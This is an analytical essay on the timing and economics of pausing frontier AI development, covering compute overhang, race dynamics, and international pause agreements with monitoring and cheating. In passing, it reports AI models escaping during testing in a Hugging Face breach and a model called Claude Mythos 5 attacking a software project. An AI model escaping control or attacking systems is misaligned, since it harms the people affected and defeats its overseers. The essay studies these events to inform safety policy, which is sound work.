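Someone could use the same reasoning to postpone every pause, since researchers will always learn more from next year's models than from this year's. The reasoning needs a test for when models are good enough to study. Amodei's examples suggest asking whether current models already show the failures that researchers want to prevent. By that test, the Hugging Face breach and Claude Mythos 5's attack on a software project gave researchers plenty to study by the autumn of 2026. They would still be unable to study failures that appear only in much stronger systems.

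### What researchers can do without stronger models

A developer that stops training stronger models can still do safety research on its existing ones. Kutasov and colleagues, for example, found their most efficient method of alignment training by working with an older Claude model. In Gan's scenario, half of the usual learning comes from research on existing models.

In practice, it is hard to write a rule that stops capabilities research but allows safety research. Carlsmith considers this one of the trickiest parts of restraint, and points out that the most extreme proposals, which would shut down almost all AI development, largely don't address it. Belrose expected governments to require approval for safety research in case it also improved capabilities, and compared the resulting delays to those the US Food and Drug Administration causes in medical research. If a pause worked that way,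 safety research would make less progress even though the models were still available.

Nate Soares of MIRI gives another reply in *A note about differential technological development*. Some research takes a long time however many people work on it. In Soares's toy model, aligning artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across the board) takes 1,000 person-years:

- 900 of them divide into five-year pieces that different people can work on at once.
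- The other 100 form four pieces that each take 25 years from start to finish.

If AGI is 26 years away, there is one year to spare. If capability research brings it forward by two years, nobody can finish the four long pieces in time, even if that research completes all the others.

Soares gives Einstein's general relativity as one example of slow work, and argues that a field sometimes has to wait for a new generation to replace its misleading concepts. One commenter objected that all the examples were mathematical or theoretical, and that engineering is easier to divide up, citing rapid technological progress in wartime. Another replied that alignment wasn't yet a well-specified engineering problem. Much of the progress since then, including the work by Kutasov and colleagues, looks like engineering. That weakens the claim that aligning current models has to wait for slow theoretical work,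 though aligning much stronger models still might.

Using AI systems as researchers only partly removes this limit. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains that extra researchers speed up progress only if they can divide the work into different useful tasks and then combine the results, since repeating a discovery adds nothing. An AI that reasons ten times as fast as a person could do 25 years of pure thought in two and a half years, but it couldn't speed up an experiment that has to wait for a long training run.

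Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares dismiss the idea of learning by building in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that nobody is close to knowing how to make AIs robustly care about what their designers want, and that growing more AIs as early as possible doesn't solve this. This doesn't adequately answer Belrose or Amodei, who claim that researchers learn from the models but not that building them is enough.

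Soares's argument is a reason to want more time in total, but not to pause early. A month of delay adds a month for slow research whether the delay comes this year or just before a dangerous system arrives.

### Two numbers that decide when to pause

The best date for a pause depends largely on how much more a month of safety research achieves with the strongest model than with the first, and on how much of what researchers learn from the first model still applies to the strongest.

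Gan varies both the yield of research and the share of early knowledge that is lost. Suppose the yield triples between the first model and the last, and half of any early knowledge is lost along the way. A month of research on the first model then leaves half a unit of useful knowledge by the time the last model arrives, while a month on the last model provides three units. Research on the last model is therefore six times as valuable for making that model safe. Research halfway along the capability range is about 2.4 times as valuable as research at the start.

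Gan then looks for the best time to start a 12-month pause in which the computing power used for capability research shifts to safety research. Gan adjusts the hazards so that the risk at full speed is always 75 percent.

| Yield with the last model | Early knowledge that survives | Best start | Risk if the pause starts at once | Risk with the best start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as with the first | All | Month 0 | 15% | 15% |
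| Three times as high | All | Month 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Same as with the first | Half | Month 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Three times as high | Half | Month 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Tripling the yield doesn't change the best date because an immediate pause already removes 89 percent of all later hazard if none of the knowledge is lost, so better research can't add much. Waiting until month 9.2 would raise that figure to about 93 percent, but by then about 9 percent of the total hazard would have passed without the extra protection.

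Waiting to pause has more to gain when half of early knowledge is lost, because an immediate pause cuts the last model's hazard by only 67 percent. If the yield also triples, a pause at month 9.2 cuts that hazard by 79 percent, enough to make up for the hazard incurred while waiting.

Even in the version of the 18-month scenario most favorable to waiting, the pause comes at month 9.2, long before the strongest models arrive. Capability rises slowly at first, so the developer has covered only about 18 percent of the capability range by then.

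The next table uses Gan's equations to compare start dates in the first and last of those four cases.

| Start of pause | Share of capability range covered | Risk if yield is constant and all knowledge survives | Risk if yield triples and half survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| Month 9.2 | 18% | 24% | 27% |
| Month 12 | 29% | 31% | 29% |
| Month 15 | 49% | 50% | 40% |

Waiting when early research would have been just as good adds more risk than starting too early. A developer that waits until month 9.2 lowers the risk by about 3 percentage points if the last column is right, but raises it by about 9 points if the column before it is right. If those were the only two possibilities, the developer would have to be about 75 percent sure of the last column before waiting made sense.

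A cap on the monthly hazard can require a later pause. In the last case, with a cap of 0.15 a month, the pause must begin between months 13.5 and 15.8. Before then, too little of the knowledge would survive to keep the final models under the cap, and after that the hazard would exceed the cap before the pause began. The best date the cap allows is month 13.5, which leaves a risk of about 32 percent. At Gan's usual cap of 0.0492, no start date works, because even an immediate pause would have to last 35.5 months.

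All four cases assume that early research is as productive as in the original scenario. Belrose's view instead implies that early research achieves very little, in which case most of a twelve-month pause at the start would be wasted. That would add little risk directly, but it could use up the delay that rivals allow, leaving none for a later pause.

### Moving fast and then waiting

Bostrom recommends developing AGI quickly and then pausing briefly before launching it, a strategy he summarizes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Before AGI exists, researchers can study only weaker systems and can't be sure which of their methods will carry over. Once it exists, they can examine the real system in a restricted environment, correct it and use it to speed up their own work. Bostrom expects a burst of safety progress then, followed by diminishing returns once researchers have made the easiest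 improvements.

One of Bostrom's scenarios has these rates:

| Period | Length | Fall in launch risk per year | Total fall over the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AGI | 5 years | 5% | 23% |
| First months with AGI | 0.3 years | 70% | 30% |
| The following year | 1 year | 25% | 25% |
| After that | 5 years | 5% | 23% |

The percentages are shares of the remaining risk. A launch risk that starts at 50 percent falls to about 39 percent over the five years before AGI, then to about 20 percent after another 1.3 years with the real system, at which point Bostrom's model favors launching. Waiting those extra 1.3 years before AGI existed would have removed only about 6 percent of the risk, compared with 48 percent afterward. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, an overview of the debate about pausing, describes a similar proposal, the "surgical pause", which also accounts for researchers'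 need for advanced models.

Bostrom recommends hurrying to AGI and then pausing late, but the case for the late pause is much stronger than the case for hurrying. In his model, if people could skip the five years before AGI, the best choice would be to skip them and then pause for the same 1.3 years. By the rates in the table, the launch risk would then be about 26 percent instead of 20. It is still the best choice in the model because it spares people alive today the five-year wait. Someone who mainly wants to avoid a catastrophe could support the late pause without the hurry.

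Bostrom and Gan also disagree about how dangerous a powerful system is during a pause. In Bostrom's basic version, a finished system poses no danger until someone launches it. A variation doubles the ordinary death rate once AGI exists, in case the world becomes more dangerous. That leaves the best pause at 1.3 years for an initial risk of 50 percent, but shortens it from 5 years to 1.3 for an initial risk of 95 percent. In Gan's model, the danger from an existing system grows so quickly that a pause stops being worthwhile before the end of the scenario. The breach at Hugging Face supports Gan's view, since the models involved escaped during testing.

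Soares doubts that the late pause would happen. In the same essay, he imagines a capabilities researcher who promises to stop at the brink and study the dangerous system then. Soares replies that little time would be left, because other developers would make the same discoveries, the field would have published most of the important ideas, and security would be poor. He adds that excited researchers would persuade themselves that it was fine to continue. Bostrom worries that a pause that comes too early could seem pointless and make people less willing to pause when it matters.

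### When the requirement is steep

If stronger models make safety research much more productive, the claim that a steep requirement outpaces research becomes weaker. In the toy example, a constant yield of 20 units a year falls behind the requirement R = C² as soon as C passes 10. But if the yield rises in proportion to capability, from 20 units a year at C = 10 to 40 at C = 20, research keeps up exactly.

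The shortfall returns if old knowledge becomes obsolete. Suppose the stock of knowledge has met the requirement so far, but each unit of capability makes 2 percent of it obsolete. Developers then have to replace the lost knowledge and add enough to meet the new requirement.

| Capability | New requirement per year | Knowledge lost per year | Yield needed | Yield if it rises with capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
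| 10 | 20 | 2 | 22 | 20 |
| 20 | 40 | 8 | 48 | 40 |
| 40 | 80 | 32 | 112 | 80 |

The new requirement and the losses both come from advances in capability, so halving the pace halves both. At C = 20, developers would need a yield of only 24 units a year and would get 40. Slowing down can therefore help even when research depends on stronger models, as long as capability keeps rising or researchers can still learn from existing models.

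A full pause forces a harder choice, because the most informative models arrive when the requirement is growing fastest and the danger is greatest. In Gan's version with a tripled yield and half of knowledge surviving, a month of research becomes about 65 percent more productive between months 12 and 17, while the hazard of keeping the current model in use rises about elevenfold. Amodei wrote in November that AI development had reached its "most treacherous stretch" and should slow down to get through it safely. If Gan's hazards are roughly right, a developer that can take only one long pause should take it while its current model is still fairly safe to keep running, even though its researchers would learn more from a later model.

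## Subtracting the compute that accumulates during a pause

Gan's estimates of what a month of delay buys assume that a developer resumes at its old pace. It may well go faster, because chip factories keep working while it waits. The extra computing power that accumulates during a pause is known as a compute overhang, and it undoes part of the delay in four steps:

1. The developer stops capability research, so capability stands still.
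2. Chipmakers keep building, so the developer's stock of chips keeps growing.
3. At the restart, the developer puts its usual share of this larger stock into capability research.
4. Capability rises faster than it would have before, and the developer makes up some of the lost time.

Catching up safely is harder when the requirement curve is convex. In the toy example, suppose a developer pauses for a year and then advances by two units of capability the next year to return to its original schedule. On the straight line R = 10C, the catch-up year always requires 20 units of new safety knowledge, exactly what research produces in a year. On the curve R = C², it requires 44 units if the pause came at C = 10 and 84 if it came at C = 20. A developer that pauses at C = 10 and then catches up completely reaches C = 12 with 140 units of knowledge, 4 short of the requirement, just as if it had never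 paused.

### Chips, ideas and unused abilities

*Cruxes for overhang*, from the research group AI Impacts, defines overhang broadly as the extent to which leading developers could quickly improve their systems if they wanted to and were allowed to. Extra chips are one source, along with better algorithms and unused abilities of existing models.

Estimates of the hardware overhang vary widely. A commenter on *Against argument from overhang risk* calculated that the same money would buy 64 times as much computing power after a three-year pause, assuming three new generations of chips, each four times as good as the last. But Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the historical improvement in cost-effectiveness at about 30 percent a year, which compounds to about 2.2 times over three years. Most of the recent growth in computing power has come from companies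 spending more, so the size of the overhang depends largely on whether they would keep raising their spending during a pause.

Algorithmic ideas can also accumulate during a pause. The same commenter expected a pause to cap only the largest training runs, which would leave people free to improve their methods on smaller models. Anthropic's six-week delay worked this way. If researchers save up unused ideas, Gan's model understates the jump at the restart because it doesn't include them.

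Unused abilities are different because people can keep finding them during a pause. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), by the AI safety company Conjecture, gives the example of chain-of-thought prompting, which means getting a model to write out its reasoning. For a few years only a small circle of people knew about it. Once it became widely known, developers trained models to do it, and the models became considerably more capable as a result.

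The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, whom Conjecture quotes, argued that holding back such improvements leads people to underestimate AI and makes later change more abrupt. Conjecture replied that using up an overhang is the same as discovering capabilities sooner. If people keep finding new uses for the current model during a pause, fewer surprises remain for the restart, but the model becomes more dangerous in the meantime. Gan assumes that the model only becomes less dangerous during a pause.

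### How much of a year's pause is left

Gan's equations show how much time a developer makes up after a 12-month pause at the start of the 18-month scenario:

1. Computing power doubles every six months, so it quadruples during the pause.
2. Research speed grows with the square root of computing power, so the developer restarts at twice its original speed.
3. Computing power keeps growing, and the climb to the final model takes about 11.2 months instead of 18.
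4. The pause and the climb together take 23.2 months, so the final model is only about 5.2 months late.

More generally, if research capacity doubles every d months, a pause of p months at the start delays the final model by

(d ÷ ln 2) × ln[1 + (2^(p/d) − 1) ÷ 2^(18/d)]

Here d is 12, because research capacity grows half as fast as computing power. By this formula, a six-month pause delays the final model by about 2.4 months and a two-year pause by about 12.5 months.

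*Cruxes for overhang* considers whether a developer would return to its old rate of progress or catch up completely, and concludes that the truth is "somewhere in the middle". Gan's scenario fits this, since the developer makes up a little over half of the lost year.

A later pause leaves less time for catching up. If the 12-month pause begins at month 12, the final model arrives about 9.3 months late. But the rest of the climb, when Gan's models are most dangerous, takes only about 3.3 months instead of six.

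### Which growth rate to use

The delay depends on how fast computing power grows, and recent estimates differ. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is doubling about every nine months, or growing about 2.5-fold a year. Growth was roughly sixfold in 2023, and Epoch AI found signs of a further slowdown, though they were not statistically significant. The total stock of chips recently grew 2.6-fold in a year. OpenAI's computing power grew faster, about fourfold a year through 2025, which matches Gan's six-month doubling.

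The table applies the formula to these rates, keeping the full-speed climb at 18 months. It also includes agentic inference capacity, a measure of how much work AI agents can do on the available chips.

| What is growing | Growth per year | Climb after a 12-month pause | Delay to the final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic inference capacity | 4.6× | 10.9 months | 4.9 months |
| OpenAI's computing power to 2025 | 4× | 11.2 months | 5.2 months |
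| World stock of AI chips in 2025 | 3× | 12.1 months | 6.1 months |
| AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5× | 12.7 months | 6.7 months |
| Nothing | 1× | 18 months | 12 months |

The results for the four growing quantities differ by less than two months, so the choice among them matters less than whether computing power grows at all.

Gan's faster rate is reasonable for a leading developer in the near term. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic's spending on computing power was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. But leading developers can outgrow the industry only by taking a larger share of its chips. Epoch AI gives the example of two companies that start with 20 percent of the world's AI computing power and quadruple theirs every year while the world's triples. Within five years, they would be using about 80 percent of it. After that, they could grow only as fast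 as the industry, so the nine-month doubling time is the safer assumption for a pause several years from now.

### What the faster climb does to the risk

A faster restart gives researchers less time to learn before the strongest models arrive. With safety research at its usual share, Gan's 12-month pause cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent if the developer resumes at its old pace. If the developer restarts without restrictions, Gan's equations give a risk of about 52 percent, so the accumulated compute cancels about a third of the pause's benefit. If the risk started at 25 percent, the pause would cut it to about 10 percent with a restart at the old pace, or about 14 percent with an unrestricted one.

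That is still much better than no pause. Gan finds that an early pause with an unrestricted restart lowers the risk by 4.7 percentage points even if researchers learn nothing. The risk falls because the developer waits while it has only the first model, which is fairly safe, and later spends less time with each of the dangerous ones.

This result depends on the assumption that a step up in capability is equally dangerous at any speed. Gan acknowledges that a fast restart could add risk if it isn't. A faster pace could plausibly make each step more dangerous, because developers would have less time to test one model before training the next. Suppose, for illustration, that doubling the pace doubled the step hazard of each unit of capability. A pause in which researchers learned nothing would then raise the risk from 75 to about 78 percent. With safety research at its usual share, the pause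 would still lower the risk, but only to about 59 percent.

### Restarting at the old pace

An overhang makes a jump possible, but a developer can choose not to make one. After a year in which computing power has quadrupled, one eighth of the developer's chips can do the work that used to take half of them. The developer can follow its original path exactly a year late and use the remaining chips for something else. If computing power doubles every nine months instead, the developer needs about a fifth of its chips to do this.

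Gan's results include two 12-month pauses that move computing power from capability research to safety. The risk is 20 percent after the first, which ends in an unrestricted restart, and 15 percent after the second, which ends in a restart at the old pace. The first pause begins at month 1.5 and the second at month 0, but the different start dates hardly affect the comparison, since Gan's equations also give about 20 percent for an unrestricted restart after an immediate pause.

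In the second case, the chips that the developer saves after the restart go to customers. The table, calculated from Gan's equations, shows what happens if those chips go to safety research instead. Every pause lasts 12 months and starts immediately.

| Safety research during the pause | Unrestricted restart | Old pace, spare chips to customers | Old pace, spare chips to safety |
|---|---|---|---|
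| Keeps its usual share | 52% | 40% | 15% |
| Gets the chips from capability research | 20% | 15% | 5% |

In the last column, safety research gets 42.5 percent of all chips during the climb, and customers keep their usual 45 percent. Researchers then learn almost twice as fast as usual for 18 months. So the accumulated chips can reduce the risk if the developer uses them for safety research.

Getting developers to restart at the old pace is difficult. They have to show restraint for 30 months, not 12, and the temptation to go faster grows as chips accumulate. Someone also has to check how they use their chips. Unused ideas are harder to limit than chips, because a developer can apply them without using more computing power. Gan (2026) calculates in *Agreements Have a Clock* that a rival that doesn't hold back can also use its own new chips to catch up sooner.

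Some people cite the overhang as a reason to develop AI as fast as possible, so that no backlog of chips builds up. Yudkowsky and Soares, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made this argument in 2023 and then rushed to build far more computing hardware. Altman's actions don't refute the argument, but they also note that an overhang can form without a pause. If training a model takes far more computing power than running it, the end of training frees enough chips to run many copies at once.

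### Whether companies would keep buying chips

The overhang would be smaller if a pause also reduced investment in chips. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* argues that a pause would likely do so, because AI is one of the main markets for advanced chips. It adds that new technologies rely on investors' enthusiasm, which even a temporary ban could dispel. Investors might return quickly once the ban ended, but researchers who had changed careers would take longer to replace.

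Demand for AI chips would probably hold up in a short pause. The five developers with the most computing power used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. If about half of their share goes to capability research, as in Gan's scenario, a pause would free less than a quarter of the world's AI chips, and developers could use those to serve customers or do safety research. The world's computing power would also keep growing even if purchases didn't increase. It roughly tripled in 2025, so about two thirds of the total at the end of the year was new, and buying the same amount again would increase that total by two thirds. If computing power grew by that much during the pause in Gan's scenario and then returned to its usual growth, the final model would be about 9.3 months late.

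A long pause could slow the buildup of compute by making it harder to finance. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June 2026 that capital spending by five large technology companies was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Such companies need savings or outside money to keep building, and lenders may be less willing to lend if they expect a long pause.

The amount of compute that accumulates also depends on construction times. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the time a project takes. Companies would probably finish many of the data centers already under construction during a short pause, which would add to the overhang. During a long pause, they might cancel later projects that would then take years to replace.

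A fall in investment would make a pause delay AI by more, but it would also reduce safety. If the stock of chips stopped growing during the pause, the developer would need its full half of computing power to resume at the old pace, leaving no chips for safety research. The risk in Gan's scenario would then be 40 or 15 percent, depending on how the developer used its chips during the pause, instead of the 15 or 5 percent in the table's last column. People who want AI's benefits soon would also have to wait longer.

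### Catch-up growth in other technologies

AI Impacts searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for a pause with an outside cause, such as a war or a ban, followed by unusually fast growth. The closest match was the land speed record. The Second World War stopped progress in 1939, and the record didn't improve significantly until 1963. Engineers had meanwhile developed jet engines for aircraft. Once a jet-powered car broke the record, speeds rose very quickly for two years, though they didn't quite return to the earlier trend.

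Other cases showed less sign of catching up:

- Fiber-optic cables improved slowly for a while and then returned to their earlier trend, but the delay was technical. The next generation needed three changes at once.
- Americans drank less alcohol after Prohibition than before it, which doesn't suggest that production had suddenly become much cheaper. AI Impacts couldn't find comparable data on costs.
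- Biologists accepted a temporary ban on recombinant DNA experiments in 1974. Strict guidelines replaced it the following year, so research didn't resume without restrictions.
- Nuclear power became cheaper in the 1960s, then more expensive as safety rules tightened. Its supporters hope that looser rules would cut construction costs tenfold, which is far less than the old trend would predict.

Warships may be another example. According to a comment on *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, the LessWrong version of the essay, tonnage figures seem to show an overhang for the US Navy between the world wars, and perhaps for the Italian navy, but not for the navies of the other great powers.

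AI Impacts concludes that an overhang after an AI pause is plausible but shouldn't be the default expectation. The historical cases support this mainly because bans rarely end cleanly. They are weaker evidence about what would happen if an AI pause did end cleanly after a year of rapid chip production, since few of them involved an essential input that was improving so quickly. The land speed record did, with the jet engine, and it showed the fastest catch-up. AI developers could also act sooner than the car builders did, because they could start using additional chips almost immediately, while the car builders had to design new vehicles around the jet engine.

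## Allowing for rivals who do not slow down

A developer that slows down may lose its lead to one that doesn't. With a convex requirement curve, each step up in capability requires more safety work than the last, so a developer gains more by skipping that work. In the toy example, skipping it for one step avoids 21 units at C = 10 and 41 at C = 20. But a catastrophe would harm every developer, so a larger shortfall in alignment also makes the race worse for all of them and makes an agreement to hold back more valuable.

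Grace's game illustrates the value of holding back. In it, two players decide whether to build something that could cause a disaster for both. The table shows a player's average gain or loss when the chance of disaster is 50 percent, as in the original game, and when it is lower.

| Chance of disaster | Build alone | Both build | Abstain while the other builds | Both abstain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
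| 20% | +5 | −3 | −10 | 0 |
| 50% | −1 | −6 | −10 | 0 |

When the chance of disaster is 20 percent, building is the best move whatever the other player does, although both lose three units if they both build. At 50 percent, a player who expects the other to abstain does better by abstaining too. Greater danger therefore makes mutual restraint easier to maintain, but a player whose rival is already building still does better by building too until the chance of disaster reaches 90 percent.

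### When safety becomes more expensive

The basic model of an AI race comes from *Racing to the precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Teams differ in skill, and each chooses a level of safety between 0, where disaster is certain if that team wins, and 1, where there is no danger. Safety slows a team down, so the team whose skill minus safety is highest wins.

Suppose one team is ahead by 0.3 and both teams consider a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. The weaker team loses nothing by abandoning safety altogether. To be sure of winning, the leader has to limit its safety level to 0.3, which leaves a 70 percent chance of disaster. A larger lead would allow a higher safety level.

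In that model, a unit of safety costs the same however capable the system is. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, let the cost rise. Their developers buy computing power and divide it between performance, which determines who wins, and safety, which determines the odds of avoiding a disaster:

performance = B × (performance compute)^β

safety = A × (safety compute)^α ÷ performance^θ

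A and B are constants. The exponents α and β set how much each kind of work benefits from extra computing power, and θ sets how quickly safety gets harder as performance rises. When the developers are identical, a higher price for computing power makes a safe outcome more likely if and only if θ is greater than α/β.

Suppose a developer multiplies both of its compute budgets by c. The extra safety work multiplies safety by c^α, but performance rises by a factor of c^β, which divides safety by c^(θβ). The net effect is to multiply safety by c^(α − θβ), so safety falls when θβ is greater than α. In that case, more expensive compute improves safety because it makes developers cut both budgets.

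In this example, α and β are both 0.5, and a developer that starts with a 90 percent chance of avoiding disaster halves both budgets.

| θ | Chance of avoiding disaster afterward | Effect of dearer compute on safety |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 88% | Lowers it |
| 1 | 90% | None |
| 2 | 93% | Raises it |

This is a formal version of the argument for slowing AI, but it depends on a rising safety tax rather than a convex requirement. Rearranging the equations shows that safety stays constant only if safety compute grows in proportion to (performance compute)^(θβ/α). The exponent is the slope of the requirement curve on Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic axes, so the condition θ > α/β means that the slope is greater than 1. A convex requirement doesn't guarantee this. If θ is 0.75 in the example, the safety compute required rises with performance to the power of 1.5, which is convex, but with performance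 compute only to the power of 0.75. The safety tax therefore falls, and more expensive compute makes disaster more likely.

Jensen and colleagues found this rule by solving the model numerically for many combinations of values, but they have not proved it. The model also covers a single round of competition, so it can't show what researchers would learn in extra time. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, Jensen's summary of the paper, connects the result to slowing AI. Jensen doubts there that changing prices is an especially promising policy, and suggests that discounts for developers that pass a safety audit would probably work better.

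The rule applies when every developer pays the same price for compute. Making compute cheaper for only one developer can reduce safety if the discount is modest, because its rivals may put less effort into safety to keep up. A very large discount increases safety, because the others can't realistically compete and the favored developer can spend most of its effort on safety. In this model, an overwhelming lead is therefore much safer than a narrow one.

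### Races between companies in one country

In Gan's model of three competing laboratories, which speed up when safety improves, the climb takes 18 months and the risk of catastrophe is 75 percent. Gan calculates that if a common rule gave all three the same research budget and maximized their joint payoff, the climb would take 69 months and the risk would be 6 percent.

The difference comes from how much each month of delay has to achieve. Under the common rule, another month is worthwhile if it lowers cumulative hazard by at least 0.0025, which compensates for receiving the rewards a month later. A competing laboratory requires a reduction of 0.083, about 33 times as much, for two further reasons:

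- It counts only a third of the hazard it creates, because its rivals bear the rest. This adds 0.005.
- A month's delay makes it less likely to win the commercial prize for leading the market. This adds 0.075.

Gan set the strength of the contest so that the laboratories would choose to devote half their computing power to capability research, as they do in the full-speed scenario. The model is therefore not evidence that real competition is this intense. Gan finds that the common rule would lower a starting risk of 25 percent to about 4 percent.

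If one laboratory acts alone and cuts its capability research almost to zero, the other two reduce theirs from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power, because they have one less serious competitor. The risk falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is about 27 percent of the reduction that the common rule would achieve.

Commitments to safety work alone don't stop companies from racing. On 29 September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. It doesn't limit their speed. Gan concludes that the accord could lower risk by increasing safety work but wouldn't slow the companies down, since each would still gain as much by going faster.

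In theory, the companies could also end the race by publishing all their capability findings immediately, since none could then get ahead. Gan points out that this would help foreign competitors too.

### How long a leader can stop alone

A rule that binds every company in one country doesn't bind companies abroad. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan adds a second country that is six months behind and keeps going at full speed. It learns from its own research and from the leader's ideas, which spread through publications, leaks and imitation.

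If the leader stops, the second source shrinks as the follower catches up, because there is less left to copy. Suppose the follower is 30 units of capability behind and advances by 5 a month, 1 from its own research and 4 from the leader's ideas. When the gap is 15 units, the leader's ideas add only 2 units a month, and near the end they add almost nothing. Catching up takes about 12 months, rather than the six it would take at the initial speed.

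In Gan's full model, the follower also needs 12 months, and 81 percent of its initial progress comes from the leader. Gan takes the 12-month assumption from the AI Futures Project. The 81 percent is calculated to fit that assumption, and nobody has measured it. In a simpler version with constant research speeds, that share would be 94 percent if the initial lead were four months and 58 percent if it were eight.

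The table shows the risk of catastrophe under several policies for the leader. The second column leaves out the follower. The third applies if the first country to finish the climb can prevent a catastrophe in the other, and the fourth applies if it can't.

| Leader's policy | Leader's risk | World's risk if the first to finish ends the danger | World's risk if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 75% | 80% | 99% |
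| 12-month pause with capability compute moved to safety | 20% | 29% | 94% |
| Cap on the monthly hazard | 65% | 97% | 99% |
| Research limited to models several months old | 68% | 87% | 97% |

A year's pause is very valuable in the third column but achieves little in the fourth. The leader's safety doesn't help much if the follower later builds the same systems with less safety knowledge. Gan assumes that the follower learns about safety half as fast as the leader does at full speed.

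The last two policies make the leader safer but raise the world's risk from 80 to 97 or 87 percent if the first to finish can end the danger. Both slow the leader mostly near the end of the climb, when its models are most dangerous. This gives the follower time to almost catch up, so the world has two very dangerous systems for longer. Spreading the delay more evenly works better. If the leader spends 5 percent of its computing power on capability research and 25 percent on safety throughout, the world's risk is 41 percent.

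Foreign competition also limits how far a country can slow its own companies. The common rule for domestic laboratories allows only 0.06 percent of computing power for capability research, and at that level the follower would overtake the leader after about 13.6 months. The leader needs to devote about 0.85 percent to capability research to stay ahead until the end.

A government can give the leader more time to pause by keeping the leader's ideas secret. Halving the rate at which they spread extends the follower's catch-up time from 12 months to about 15, and if the leader uses the extra time to pause, the world's risk falls from 29 to 18 percent. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, as chip controls might do, extends the catch-up time to only about 13.3 months. If the leader again pauses for the extra time, the risk falls to 24 percent. Neither risk figure includes the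 cost of the policy or the chance that it fails.

### How long an agreement can last

If both countries pause for a year and continue safety research, the world's risk is 27 percent, only slightly lower than the 29 percent from a pause by the leader alone. But an agreed pause can last longer. A two-year mutual pause lowers the risk to about 7 percent, and a three-year pause lowers it to about 2 percent. These figures assume that both sides comply and that the first to finish can end the danger. If it can't, the risk after a two-year mutual pause is 79 percent.

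Either country might cheat, and a secret program that starts later in the pause can move faster because chips keep accumulating. If the follower cheated at the start, it would need 12 months to reach the paused leader. After a year of compliance it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7, even though the visible gap in capability wouldn't have changed.

Gan uses a game to work out when both countries would still choose to keep the agreement. The payoffs are invented, and each country prefers the outcomes in this order:

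| Outcome for a country | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Cheats successfully | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| Waits while the other advances | 0.6 |

If one country catches the other cheating in time, it restarts its own program and both end up racing. Monitoring doesn't have to be very reliable to deter cheating. With a 32 percent chance of detection, cheating has an expected value of about 2.5 (0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0), the same as complying. But a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68 percent of the time, so a government that wanted protection from an irrational or mistaken rival would need much better monitoring.

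As the catch-up time shrinks, inspectors have to work faster to keep that 32 percent chance, and monitoring costs more. Neither country will pay more than 1.5, because that is how much better a mutual pause is than a race. In the example, the cost reaches this limit 18.9 months into the pause, when the follower could catch up in 6.9 months.

The table shows how long both countries would still find a planned three-year pause worthwhile when one condition changes at a time.

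| Change to the example | Agreement lasts until |
|---|---|
| None | Month 18.9 |
| Both sides do the same amount of safety research, with verification | Month 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | Month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It never begins |
| Restarting takes two months | Month 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months instead of six | Month 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | It never begins |

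Matching safety research helps because it makes the pause safer and therefore more valuable to both sides. The 31.8 months comes from cheaper monitoring alone. Adding matched research can't raise that figure because the model's coverage ends there. From that point, the pause would be due to end before a cheating follower could catch up. The AI Futures Project's Plan A calls for a five-year pause, which would need monitoring to keep improving or some other way to offset the growth in computing power.

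The model may overstate the follower's incentive to cheat, because it counts overtaking the paused leader as a decisive victory. But in the simulation, the leader still finishes the climb first after restarting on schedule, at about month 40. If finishing first is what matters, the follower gains much less by cheating.

A steeper requirement curve can strengthen or undermine the agreement. The example assumes a 40 percent risk of catastrophe if both countries race and 20 percent if only one advances. By Gan's formulas, raising the first risk to 50 percent extends the agreement to about month 28, because avoiding the race is worth more. Above about 53 percent, the agreement collapses. A country that caught its rival cheating would rather wait than join the race, so its threat to restart would no longer be credible.

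The same problem appears when Gan replaces the game's invented risks with those from the 18-month scenario, where a race carries an 80 percent risk. The countries can then sustain an agreement only between months 6.1 and 10.4, after some safety research has made the threat credible and before monitoring becomes too expensive. If a race carries a 25 percent risk instead, the threat is credible from the start, but the countries gain so little from an agreement that it lasts only until month 0.1, or until month 5.3 if monitoring costs half as much. Cooperation would therefore require the two countries to agree roughly on how large their shared danger is.

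### The dispute over stopping alone

In late 2026, people who agreed that AI was advancing too fast still disagreed about whether anyone should stop before rivals did. In September, Amodei argued for slowing the pace but warned that not building AI could put it "in the hands of authoritarian powers". Amodei again rejected stopping altogether in November, when announcing Anthropic's six-week delay. Lifland quotes Amodei's reasons, which were that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits and that it can be built safely. Amodei added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe development was impossible.

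The AI Futures Project wants the US to pause AI research and development as soon as possible. Lifland argues that this would buy time and show China that the US was serious about negotiating a joint slowdown. If the negotiations failed and China's government seemed determined to race, the US would resume as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down. Lifland wants an agreement mainly because the US lead is far shorter than the many years of slowdown needed to make the risk very small.

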